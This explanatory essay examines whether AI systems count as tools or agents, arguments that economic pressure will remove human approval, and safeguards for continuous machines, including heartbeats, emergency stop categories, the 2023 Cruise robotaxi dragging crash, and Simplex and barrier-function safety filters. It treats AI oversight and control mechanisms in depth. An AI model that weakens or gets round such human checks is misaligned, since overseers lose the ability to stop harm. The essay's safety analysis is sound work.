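*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) focuses more on the bounds of a task. Many arguments about dangerous AI involve instrumental goals, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources, which would help with almost any long-term aim. Drexler argues that these goals are closely linked to final goals that have indefinite scope and concern the indefinite future, and that most useful work doesn't involve such final goals. A translation program may need extensive knowledge of chemistry and history, but its task is only to turn one text into another. *AI Services (CAIS)*, an encyclopedia entry on Drexler's idea, defines an AI service as a system that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. This definition doesn't require the system to wait for a query or to leave the action to a person.

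Goal-directedness is harder to define. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse on the middle one of three icy squares. If it heads right, it ends up on the right with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips to the left otherwise. There is cheese on the right with probability *q* = 0.9, and otherwise on the left. Its chance of finding the cheese by heading right is

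$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7$$

compared with 0.3 for heading left. Now suppose the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the opposite way, with *p* = 0.25. Heading right then gives it only a 0.3 chance, so a mouse that has learned about the ice will head left in order to end up on the right. A stone that happens to fit a water pipe also produces a result, since it blocks the flow perfectly, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. By this definition, the mouse is an agent and the stone isn't.

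The sixth criterion is non-agentic design. In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would develop theories to explain what it observes and answer questions about them with explicit probabilities, instead of taking actions in the world to imitate or please people. Unlike Karnofsky's tool, which could contain the same planning program as an agent with a different last line, Scientist AI is meant to leave out the part that pursues goals.

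### Applying them to five systems

None of these writers classified all five systems in the table, so its answers come from applying their definitions. "Yes" means the system counts as a tool by that criterion, and "disputed" means there is a reasonable case on both sides.

| Criterion | Thermostat | Data-centre controller | Language-instructed robot | Full-duplex voice model | AURA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
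| Activation | No | No | Disputed | Disputed | No |
| Execution | No | No | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| Breadth | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Bounds | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Goal-directedness | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| Non-agentic design | No | No | No | No | No |

A household robot may stand idle until someone activates it with a request, such as putting away the watering can. It waits for instructions between tasks but not during them, so it still waits more than a thermostat does.

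A full-duplex voice model computes an output for every frame, so its software doesn't wait. But the models that Peng and colleagues tested spoke mainly after a direct question or a silence. Such a model fails the criterion if we judge it by when the program runs, though it might nearly pass if we judge it by when it affects the user. The second standard seems closer to what people want from a tool that waits. However, nothing in the design of these models prevents them from speaking at any moment.

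A voice model's speech is a weaker reason to call it an agent than its ability to hand tasks to another model. Karnofsky thought of Watson as an agent when it spoke its answers on *Jeopardy!*, but a spoken answer in a quiz counts as a move in the game. When a voice model tells someone a train time, the listener can still choose to take the bus. A voice model that hands tasks to a second model still only provides information if the second model can just search the web or read files, but the two together act if the second model can buy the train ticket.

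AURA 2.0 raises the same question because it can call outside tools without being asked. Li and colleagues trained it mainly to look things up, and Karnofsky would have allowed a tool a few safe actions for fetching data. In half of the training samples that needed no outside tool, Li and colleagues still offered the model one to four random ones so that it would learn not to call them needlessly. This may make such calls rarer, but whether AURA 2.0 is a tool or an agent still depends on which outside tools somebody connects. With a search engine, it stays close to Karnofsky's idea of a tool, but connecting an oven control would make it an agent without any change to the model.

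The voice model is the only system here whose breadth is disputed. GPT-Live can talk about almost anything and can pass hard questions to GPT-6 Astra, so together they are general and highly capable. When used only for conversation, they have little autonomy and so fall outside the combination of autonomy, generality and capability that Aguirre wants to prevent. They come closer to that combination if they also complete long tasks on a user's computer.

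A robot running Figure's Helix 2.5 counts as a tool mostly because it isn't very capable yet. It finished 56% of its household tasks, so it is autonomous and fairly general but far from matching the best people. A much more capable version could stop counting as a tool even if it received the same instructions and ran the same control loop.

**Bounds.** A thermostat controls one quantity, but its job never ends, and the same is true of the data-centre controller. Whether they are bounded depends on whether "bounded duration" means that the machine stops or that it considers only the near future. Drexler mentions both short tasks and short time horizons, but his argument about instrumental goals depends more on the horizon. Google's 2016 system predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, or 12 of the controller's five-minute cycles, although the plant runs for years. A system that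 compares its options over an hour has little reason to acquire resources for next year, so both controllers are probably tools by this criterion. If the developers instead scored each action by the building's energy bill over the next decade, the control loop would look the same, but the case for calling the system bounded would be much weaker.

AURA 2.0 has the opposite combination of broad scope and short horizon. Its topics are open-ended, and no event completes its job of making useful remarks. Its memory has no fixed size either. The software summarises old video in 30-second slices and later merges four slices into one, but it keeps the merged summaries, which accumulate at about 30 an hour. But Li and colleagues trained the model on examples of good responses, without reinforcement learning, so training didn't reward it for the later effects of its remarks. AURA 2.0 doesn't fit the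 definition of a bounded service very well, but it also lacks the long-term goals that worried Drexler.

The robot and the voice model pass because their tasks normally end, the robot's when the can is in the bin and the voice model's when the user hangs up. If the robot were told to "keep the kitchen tidy", its task would have no normal end, like the thermostat's.

**Goal-directedness.** Every answer in this row depends on what counts as part of the system. Kenton and colleagues imagine someone changing a heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, like the controller with the miswired valve, so it isn't an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement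 learning, where the training process is an agent but the frozen policy it produces generally isn't.

They argue that the wider view is often the relevant one for detecting goal-directed behaviour, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from their makers. This is useful for deciding where to look for the goals, but less useful for classifying machines, because a route planner's designers would also have built it differently if roads had worked differently.

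On the narrower view, the data-centre controller may be the closest to an agent, although it is one of the narrowest systems in the table. Its savings rose as its training data grew, and those data presumably included the results of its own actions. If an engineer replaced a pump with one that had the opposite effect, new records would show the change, and retraining could alter the controller's choices without anyone redesigning it. For a robot trained on recorded demonstrations, or for AURA 2.0, retraining on the same examples would change nothing, so someone would have to make new examples that suited the new conditions.

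Models with a long memory are harder to classify. If a user tells a voice model that she can't hear it, the model may respond differently for the rest of the conversation even though its network hasn't changed. One could call this a new policy or the old policy applied to a new input. Kenton and colleagues say only that frozen policies are "in general" not agents, which allows for exceptions like this.

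None of the five systems has a non-agentic design. The thermostat, the data-centre controller and the robot are built to change something physical, and the voice model and AURA 2.0 are trained to behave as a good conversation partner would. The networks that predict a data centre's temperature come closest to Scientist AI, but the program around them uses their predictions to choose an action.

### Is activation a poor criterion?

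One objection to classifying systems by whether they wait for a query is that it groups a thermostat with a general-purpose robot in the middle of a task, since both act on a clock. The robot can walk around a house, use knives and injure someone, while the thermostat can make a room uncomfortable. The criterion therefore doesn't seem very useful for judging danger.

The query-driven definition of a tool also fails for an extremely capable AI that answers only when asked, because it would put that AI in the same category as Google Maps. Gwern quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that even a question-answering AI that works exactly as intended could give its operator enormous power, which the operator might misuse. Having the AI wait for questions wouldn't reduce that risk.

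But the objection applies to other criteria too. Execution and non-agentic design also group the thermostat with the robot, and goal-directedness treats a thermostat and a robot's frozen network much the same. In the table, the thermostat and the data-centre controller get the same six answers, although one switches a heater and the other uses neural networks to cool a large building. Aguirre's criterion best separates a thermostat from a very capable robot because he included the robot's dangerous qualities in it. If grouping the thermostat with the robot ruled out activation as a criterion, it would also rule out Karnofsky's distinction.

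A category can also be useful when its members aren't equally dangerous, as "mammal" is even though it covers both mice and bears. The objection shows that activation can't be used to measure danger, but not that it's irrelevant whether a system waits to be activated.

The best reply is that people valued waiting for a query as a safeguard, whether or not it shows that a system is a tool. Many trains have a handle that the driver must keep holding, and the brakes come on if the driver lets go. The handle is useful on both a miniature railway and an express train, even though it doesn't distinguish between them. Software that does nothing by default is a similar precaution, because it stays idle if everyone forgets about it. How much the lack of this safeguard matters depends on what the system can do. It is fine for a thermostat to run without waiting, but there should be a good reason for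 letting a powerful robot do so.

This reply is convincing, but it makes waiting less important than the phrase "query-driven tool" suggests. Waiting serves only one of a query's five functions, starting the work. If a robot waits for an instruction and then sends its motors 1,500 commands that no one reads, the waiting protects people from the robot moving when they don't expect it, but not from a bad movement during the task.

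Making a program wait for requests also protects people less when they stop reading its answers. Gwern argues that the more people use and trust a tool, the less they will check its recommendations before following them. People can then carry out the program's advice almost automatically, even though it is idle between requests.

### Does economic pressure turn tools into agents?

Gwern argues that tools won't remain tools for long, because people usually want a result and advice is only a substitute. For example, they want to arrive somewhere without driving, so a company that sells the trip should beat one that sells directions. Regulation and fear of disasters may slow this down, but he expects the pressure to turn tools into agents to persist.

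Part of his argument comes from Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process can gain from speeding up one of its steps. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time, then even an infinitely fast machine can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1}{h}$$

In Gwern's example, a person supervises a program that trades shares within fractions of a second. If she causes half of the delay, the process can never become more than twice as fast while she stays in it.

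The effect is much larger for a robot. Suppose each model call takes 150 milliseconds and a person needs 2 seconds to approve the result. Approval takes up 93% of the cycle, so even an instant model would make the cycle only 7.5% faster, while removing the person would make it 14 times faster. If the developers later cut the call to 50 milliseconds, removing the person would make the cycle 41 times faster. The incentive to remove the person therefore grows as the model gets faster.

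Real-time tasks seem to make this argument even stronger, because a late answer may be worthless. A tokamak controller that waited for approval of each command couldn't do its job, so nobody has to weigh whether approval would be worthwhile.

For the same reason, though, the tokamak is weak evidence for Gwern's prediction that people will abandon tools for agents because agents compete better. The fast controllers replaced other automatic controllers, not a person who read recommendations and approved them. Because of their speed, such systems were never tools in Karnofsky's sense, so they aren't examples of a tool turning into an agent.

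Google's data centres do show that change, but speed had little to do with it. The managers had five minutes for each set of recommendations and found the work too tiresome. Having enough time for people to take part doesn't give a company a reason to keep paying them. Gwern also argues that people are expensive and hard to find, and says that the US Air Force has great difficulty hiring and keeping enough pilots to oversee its drones. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where human players chose among moves suggested by computers, he says that from about 2007 games increasingly depended on human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

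Gwern also argues that agents will become more intelligent than tools because they can choose what to learn from. Random recordings of a robot arm would contain hardly any successful grips, whereas an arm that tries a grip, sees the result and tries again can improve. Recorded human demonstrations solve part of this problem because they contain many successful grips, but a robot that makes a mistake may reach a position that no demonstration covers and then make more mistakes. This is a particular concern for systems that run all day, because Gwern notes that the resulting losses can grow with the square of the running time, so a run twice as long could lose four times as much.

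The robot in the kitchen can use what was learned elsewhere instead of experimenting itself. The TCV network learned in a simulator, and Drexler points out that AI developers routinely separate learning from use in this way. Gwern's argument about intelligence is therefore a stronger reason to train systems as agents than to deploy systems that keep learning.

Drexler also thinks that competition will transfer only some decisions to machines. He agrees that the need for speed favours direct AI control of missiles, vehicles and financial trades. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and less clear goals, and they allow more time. An AI that could make an excellent decision could also suggest several excellent options, and even a person in a hurry could pick one.

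Most of the continuous systems here follow this division. Physicists choose the shape of the plasma and the network sets the coil voltages. Similarly, someone chooses where the watering can should go and the robot moves it. The data-centre case shows that people can also hand higher-level decisions to AI. Operators let it choose a building's temperature settings, even though that decision isn't urgent. Drexler could reasonably call the decision tactical because it has a clear goal and fairly low stakes. His argument would be harder to defend if companies also let AI decide how much risk to accept in exchange for lower bills.

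In Gwern's example of the car, the passenger still chooses the destination. AURA 2.0 takes over a choice of that kind when it decides what to talk about, and slow human approval can't explain why its developers wanted this. The woman in the kitchen had plenty of time to ask about the tea towel, but she hadn't noticed it. A system that waits for queries can't help with a danger its user doesn't know about, so there would be demand for systems that speak first even if people could approve every action instantly.

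## What starts, limits and stops a system that receives no queries?

Robots, industrial controllers and driverless cars don't receive queries, so they need separate ways of starting work, setting the task and ending it. Engineers developed many of these methods long before machines ran on neural networks, and some replace the query much better than others.

### Switching on once

A person normally starts a continuous system by engaging it, which means putting it into a mode where it keeps acting until something stops it. A driver presses the lane-keeping button, or a technician turns a key on a robot's control panel from "manual" to "automatic". That one act starts everything the machine does next, which for the robot on an eight-hour shift is 1.44 million control steps.

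Engineers set conditions that must be met before a system can start. A lane-keeping system might not switch on if its camera can't detect the lane lines, and an industrial robot normally won't run in automatic mode while the gate to its enclosure is open. Under IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, releasing an emergency stop button must not restart a machine. Someone has to give a separate command, ideally after checking that nobody is still inside the enclosure.

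These rules make a careless start less likely, but a person still doesn't decide on each piece of work. A passenger who orders a robotaxi makes something like a query, but the car also drives between rides. On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. The car had no passengers (Koopman 2024, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*) and no safety driver.

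Engaging a system therefore gives the user less control than the query it replaces. A robot that someone engages and forgets about keeps doing the same task until its battery runs out, whereas a route planner produces no more routes once its user stops asking for them.

### Setting a task for situations nobody has seen

A thermostat's task is a setpoint, and a household robot's may be a standing instruction such as "keep the kitchen tidy". Both apply to situations that hadn't arisen when the person gave them, such as somebody leaving a window open after the thermostat was set to 20 °C.

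Developers can limit the range of such situations by defining the conditions under which a system is designed to run. These conditions, called the "operational design domain", are central to SAE J3016, a document from the engineering society SAE International that defines terms for automated driving. A robotaxi's domain might be certain streets in one city, at up to 35 miles an hour, without snow or heavy fog. J3016 also sorts automated driving into levels. At level 3, the car asks a person to take over when it is about to leave its domain, while at level 4 it has to handle the situation itself.

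A route planner rarely has a limit like this. It will plan a route through a snowstorm, and the driver has to check the weather. A robotaxi that stays within its domain will not make that trip, no matter who requests it.

But a domain covers only conditions that its designers thought of and that the machine can detect. The learned controller on EXL-50U, for example, kept running after the plasma had stopped behaving like the model it was trained on. Limits on streets, speeds and weather wouldn't have prevented the Cruise accident either, because the car was driving below the speed limit on an ordinary city street and, according to Koopman, the investigators didn't mention environmental conditions as a contributing factor.

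Robots that work near people also have limits on speed and force. The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which has a 2025 edition. Its reduced speed limit is 250 millimetres a second in manual mode, when a technician may be standing next to the arm.

If a robot may touch people, its designers also have to limit how hard it can hit or squeeze them. The usual limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification that was incorporated into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, according to the website Humanoid Liability. Under the specification, a robot may trap a person's hand with a force of up to 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms. The limit is twice as high for a brief bump from which the hand can recoil.

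A force limit can be turned into a speed limit with the formula

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_H}+\frac{1}{m_R}\right)^{-1}$$

where *F*<sub>max</sub> is the force limit, *k* is the stiffness of the part of the body, and *m<sub>H</sub>* and *m<sub>R</sub>* are the effective masses of that part and of the robot. For a bump to the chest, the specification gives a force limit of 280 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kilograms. If the robot's effective mass is 10 kilograms, *μ* is 8 kilograms and the arm may move at up to 280 ÷ √200,000 = 0.63 metres a second.

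Engineers can calculate a robot's speed limit before anyone switches it on, and the controller can apply the limit at every control step, whatever instruction the robot has received. In this respect, the speed limit is a stronger control than the query it replaces, because a typed request doesn't normally physically restrict the harm an answer can do. The speed limit doesn't ensure that the task is sensible, though, and a robot moving at half the permitted speed can still pour coffee into a laptop.

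### Stopping when a person lets go

The simplest way to end continuous work is a session limit, like the preset window on EXL-50U. A company could end each voice conversation after seven minutes if its model became unreliable in the eighth. A session limit works even if nobody is paying attention, but it ends the session regardless of what is happening at the time.

Some other machines have a hold-to-run control, which works like the train driver's handle. The machine moves only while somebody keeps pressing a button, so it runs only with that person's continued consent. Like a system that waits for queries, it does nothing unless a person acts.

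Technicians who teach a robot new movements often have to stand within its reach, so they carry a three-position enabling device. The robot can move only while they hold the device's switch in its middle position. Letting go stops the robot, and so does squeezing harder, because a frightened person may clench their hand instead of opening it. At 250 millimetres a second, an arm moves 125 millimetres in the half-second someone might take to react.

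These controls can limit a system more strongly than the end of a query does. A route planner runs until it finishes its calculation, whereas an enabling device lets a technician stop a robot mid-movement, and also stops it if the technician faints and lets go. But this protection applies only while someone is holding the switch, and factories buy robots to work without a technician holding one all day.

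### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a short message that one device sends to another at regular intervals to show that it is still working and connected. Suppose an operator supervises a mobile robot from a tablet. A simplified version of the software could look like this:

```
every 100 milliseconds, on the tablet:
    send a heartbeat

every control step, on the robot:
    if the last heartbeat arrived more than 300 milliseconds ago:
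        discard the queued actions
        brake
```

A robot that works in action chunks may already have the next second of movement queued, so it has to discard those actions.

If the robot is travelling at speed *v*, the timeout is *T* and the brakes slow it at a rate *a*, the distance it covers after the last heartbeat is

$$d = vT + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

If messages stop while the robot is moving at 1 metre a second, with a timeout of 0.3 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, it travels 0.3 metres before the timeout expires and 0.1 metres while it brakes, or 0.4 metres in total. At 2 metres a second, the total is 1 metre. A car at 30 metres a second with the same timeout and braking would need 99 metres.

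A shorter timeout reduces the distance the robot travels before stopping but causes more needless stops. Suppose the wireless network loses 1% of heartbeats at random. The tablet sends 864,000 a day, and the robot stops if three in a row are lost, which should happen about once a day. With a timeout of 0.2 seconds, losing two in a row would be enough, so the robot would stop about 86 times a day, travelling 10 centimetres less each time. Real networks tend to lose several messages together, so both daily figures are probably too low. Turn-based voice systems face much the same trade-off when they wait for silence, except that silence makes them start responding rather than stop.

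A heartbeat also proves less than an enabling device does. It shows that the tablet is on and connected, but the operator may have put it down and walked away. Heartbeats between two programs can mislead too. If one part of a program sends them while another part does the work, they may continue after the work has frozen. Engineers can avoid this by having the control loop itself send each heartbeat after it completes a step.

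### Standing still as work

If a chatbot's server loses power, the user gets no answer. This can be annoying, and occasionally worse if the question was urgent, but it doesn't directly cause physical harm. Losing power is also fairly safe for many industrial arms. Electricity holds their brakes open, so when the power fails, springs close the brakes and the arm stays where it is.

A robot that balances on two legs is different. Imagine it as a single heavy point at the top of a light rod of length *l*, standing on a pivot. Once the rod leans at a small angle *θ*, gravity makes it lean further, and the acceleration is proportional to the lean:

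$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = \frac{g}{l}\,\theta$$

If the rod starts at rest with a lean of *θ*₀, the solution is

$$\theta(t) \approx \theta_0 \cosh\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{g}{l}}\;t\right)$$

where *g* is 9.81 metres per second squared. Suppose the weight is 1 metre above the floor and leans by 1°, which hardly anyone would notice. Without control, it leans by about 1.5° after 0.3 seconds, 2.5° after half a second and 11° after one second. By then it is falling at 36° a second. A real robot has feet, knees and friction, so the figures would differ, but its controller can't simply go quiet for a second either.

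The 0.3-second heartbeat timeout could still work for such a robot if losing contact stops its walking but not its balancing. IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories that engineers can use to distinguish the two. The table applies them to an industrial arm and a standing humanoid robot.

| Category | What happens | Industrial arm | Standing humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power immediately | The brakes close | The robot falls |
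| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a stop, then lose power | The arm stops, then the brakes close | The robot can sit or kneel first, if there is time |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a stop and keep their power | The arm holds its position | The robot stands still and keeps balancing |

In category 2, a humanoid keeps sending commands to its motors even when it looks switched off. With Figure's System 0, standing still for a minute would take 60,000 sets of motor commands. A bug or an empty battery could still make the robot fall on somebody.

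IEC 60204-1 requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, so the motors lose power either immediately or after the machine has stopped. The rule suits a lathe, which is harmless without power. But a humanoid robot needs power to stay standing, so an emergency stop either drops it or makes it lower itself to the floor, and either could injure someone whose arm is caught underneath.

### A standard for robots that can fall over

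Existing robot standards don't deal with this problem well. BSI, the British standards body, says that ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, excludes industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. It also says that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, and that ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't address industrial sites.

A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is supposed to fill them. The draft uses "actively controlled stability" for robots that need active control to stay balanced and can become unstable without power. The definition covers robots with two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. By June 2026, the draft had reached the committee consultation stage, so its requirements can still change.

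In ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026), Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, says more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part in the project. She expects publication around May 2028, 36 months after the project's approval, which she calls quick for a standard. Novanta, a company in the working group, also gives a three-year timeline in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, but counts from July 2025. The German standards body DIN lists a project to also adopt the document as a European standard.

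Even when finished, ISO 25785-1 will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It excludes household robots, such as the humanoids that Figure tested in 30 homes. The draft refers readers to ISO 13482 and other standards for these. Part 1 covers only the robot itself, and a second part will cover fitting it into a particular workplace.

### The minimal risk condition

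A driverless car stays upright without power, but it can't stop safely everywhere. Stopping may be right on a quiet street but very dangerous in the middle lane of a motorway or on a level crossing. SAE J3016 therefore uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. At level 4, the car has to reach this condition without help from a person.

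The term "minimal risk condition" is a little misleading. Koopman points out that the risk doesn't have to be the lowest possible, and that J3016 explicitly isn't a safety standard. A car may be in a minimal risk condition whether it is parked on the hard shoulder or stopped in a traffic lane, though the shoulder is usually safer.

Cruise used five "degraded states" to determine whether and how a car stopped after a malfunction, according to investigators' documents in a regulatory filing by the company (Cruise, 2024). In the mildest, a car could finish its shift. In the second, it completed its trip and returned for repair, and in the third, it pulled over and parked. In the fourth, it slowed gradually while steering out of places such as intersections. In the last, when it had completely lost its main driving functions, it stopped quickly in its lane.

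The order makes sense, because a car with fewer working parts should attempt a simpler manoeuvre. But the better options need the most information. To pull over, the software has to detect where the edge of the road is and whether anything is in the way.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

After a collision, Cruise's software used a separate procedure to decide whether the car should pull over or stay put. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the choice depended on who else was involved, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. In many cases, the car would pull over out of traffic.

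On the evening of 2 October, the robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. When the light turned green, both drove across the intersection. A woman had started to cross the road on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the robotaxi.

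Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the technical causes. The times in the table come from Exponent's analysis and are measured from the moment the robotaxi touched her.

| Time in seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
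| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts braking and steers slightly to the right |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at about 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over with her underneath |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers a degraded state |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

The car stood still for a twentieth of a second, then dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres an hour. She survived with severe injuries. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over.

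Exponent traced the second movement to two errors. The car's body hid most of the woman from its lidar, the laser sensors that the collision software used to locate objects. The lidar detected only her raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane, so the software classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. The car would have made an emergency stop for a frontal collision, but for a side collision it was supposed to stop in the outermost lane.

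The car was already in the outermost lane, so it didn't need to move. But its map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place, and the software determined that it hadn't yet reached an acceptable place to stop. The car would probably have stayed where it was if either the map or the impact location had been correct, although it could have stood still without using either one.

Exponent found no sign that a hardware failure or software fault could have contributed to the crash. The car's design couldn't handle the situation, even with the parts working as intended. A camera on the left side of the car had the woman's lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't identify or track them. The dragging finally ended because her body resisted the car's motion, which caused a difference in wheel speeds. According to Koopman, Cruise's data suggest that the car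 might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres.

Memory also mattered. The robotaxi had tracked the woman for more than 35 seconds before its tracking became intermittent. Koopman argues that the car in effect forgot a pedestrian whom another car had just hit a few feet away. A record that someone had been nearby and then disappeared would have been a good reason for the car not to move.

### Was the crash avoidable?

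Exponent and Koopman emphasize different points about the first impact. Exponent calculated that the car would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact to avoid hitting her, which was about when she landed in its lane. It concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman stresses that a computer could have braked in time if it had responded immediately, and that the car had enough information to detect the danger earlier. Already 4.8 seconds before she hit the robotaxi, the car's predictions for the Nissan and the woman were consistent with a collision between them, but the software only checked for conflicts with the car's own path.

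The dragging is much harder to dispute. Exponent acknowledges that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on. Koopman advises readers to assume that both commissioned reports put Cruise in the best possible light, which makes this admission more convincing. Cruise's consent order with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, also describes the car stopping, moving again and dragging the woman. In announcing the order, NHTSA criticised Cruise for leaving these details out of two crash reports.

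The crash doesn't show how often such a manoeuvre goes wrong. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that its collision software could contribute to another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. The 950 recalled cars would cover 10 million miles in about 15 weeks if each drove 100 miles a day. Cruise's cars had driven just over 5 million miles in total, too few to test the estimate. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the investigation, lists five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three of them with injuries.

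Cruise updated its software and said that, with the update, the car would have remained stationary. Koopman goes further, arguing that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every pedestrian is certain, including anyone who may be under the car, and that a short wait for remote help is justified even if it holds up traffic. His later article, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), adds that a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging.

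Waiting in place can also cause problems, as Cruise knew. Its stranded cars had already blocked streets and obstructed emergency services in San Francisco, and Koopman suspects that criticism of these incidents encouraged a design that cleared the road quickly. Stopping continuous work is therefore often a weaker safeguard than ending a query, which can be done without deciding where a machine should be, what it should keep doing or who might be underneath it. The robotaxi had to settle all of this in a twentieth of a second, using the same sensors and map that had just misled it.

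## What checks an action that nobody can read first?

Nobody can read a fast robot's commands before they take effect, so engineers use another program, called a safety filter, to check them. Unlike a person, the filter can check all 1.44 million commands in an eight-hour shift, but it can only check them against conditions that somebody built into it beforehand.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

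Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* uses sorting to explain one way to build such a check. A programmer has a slow sorting program that she has proved correct and a fast one that is too complicated to verify. She can still use the fast one safely if a small, verified checker stops it from adding, deleting or changing items and then goes through the list once to confirm the order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead. The result is always correct, even if a person does the sorting in place of the fast program.

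The Simplex architecture applies the same arrangement to machines. It combines a complex controller, which may be a neural network, with a simple controller that engineers have verified and a switch that chooses between them. A program can check whether a list is in order, but it often can't tell whether a steering command is correct. Under Sha's rule, the switch therefore rejects a command that might make the machine unstable and accepts any other command without proof that it is correct.

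Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, write the switching rule as an algorithm. Simplified, it looks like this:

```
every control step:
    proposed = complex_controller(state)
    next_state = predict(state, proposed)
    if next_state is in the safe set:
        send proposed
    else:
        send simple_controller(state)
```

The safe set is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A car two feet from a wall and heading for it at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because no controller can stop it in time.

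Suppose a delivery robot is driving towards a wall at 2 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 0.4 metres to stop. At 0.50 metres from the wall, another 20-millisecond step at full speed would take it to 0.46 metres, so the switch allows the step. At 0.42 metres, the same command would take it to 0.38 metres, where it could no longer stop in time. The simple controller brakes instead, and the robot stops 2 centimetres from the wall.

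The simple controller only has to keep the machine safe or make it safe again, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains. It doesn't need to do the robot's job. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the older 747's. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the simpler one can handle.

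The complex controller can also be a human pilot. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a tight turn, and the jet dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover. Around the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled the jet up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

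Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers of this system ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. During development, one pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. The designers therefore measured how late pilots would pull up, and set the system to act with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

Engineers also have to decide when to return control to the complex controller. The traditional design never does, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). That may be acceptable for a flight that ends in an hour, but a warehouse robot would permanently lose its complex controller after one bad command. Phan and colleagues' version can switch back to the complex controller, a neural network, which it retrains after an unsafe command. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using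 the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also lets a mobile robot switch back once the robot is safe and stable.

### A speed limit that depends on distance

Simplex either accepts a command or replaces it. A control barrier function makes it possible to change the command only as much as necessary. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the method. Engineers choose a function *h* of the machine's state *x* such that the state is safe whenever

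$$h(x) \ge 0$$

The filter then allows only actions that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha\,h$$

where *α* is a positive constant in the simplest version. The left side is the rate at which the safety margin changes. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly when it is small, and it may not shrink at all once it reaches zero. From the allowed actions, the filter picks the one closest to what the policy proposed.

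Suppose a robot is 0.8 metres from a person and must stay at least 0.5 metres away. Then *h* = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 metres. If the robot moves straight towards the person at speed *v*, the margin shrinks by *v* every second. With *α* = 2 per second, the condition becomes

$$v \le 2 \times 0.3 = 0.6 \text{ metres a second}$$

If the policy commands 1.0 metre a second, the filter sends 0.6. At a distance of 0.6 metres, the cap falls to 0.2. If the policy kept commanding full speed, the margin would be about 4 centimetres after one second and would keep shrinking without reaching zero. The robot therefore slows down smoothly, whereas the delivery robot in the Simplex example drove at full speed until it had to brake hard.

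The calculation is only as accurate as its measurements. Suppose the reading of 0.8 metres is 273 milliseconds old, about the time a model call takes over a slow cloud link. At 0.6 metres a second, the robot has since moved 16 centimetres closer, so the true distance is about 0.64 metres. The cap should be about 0.27 metres a second, but the filter is allowing more than twice that.

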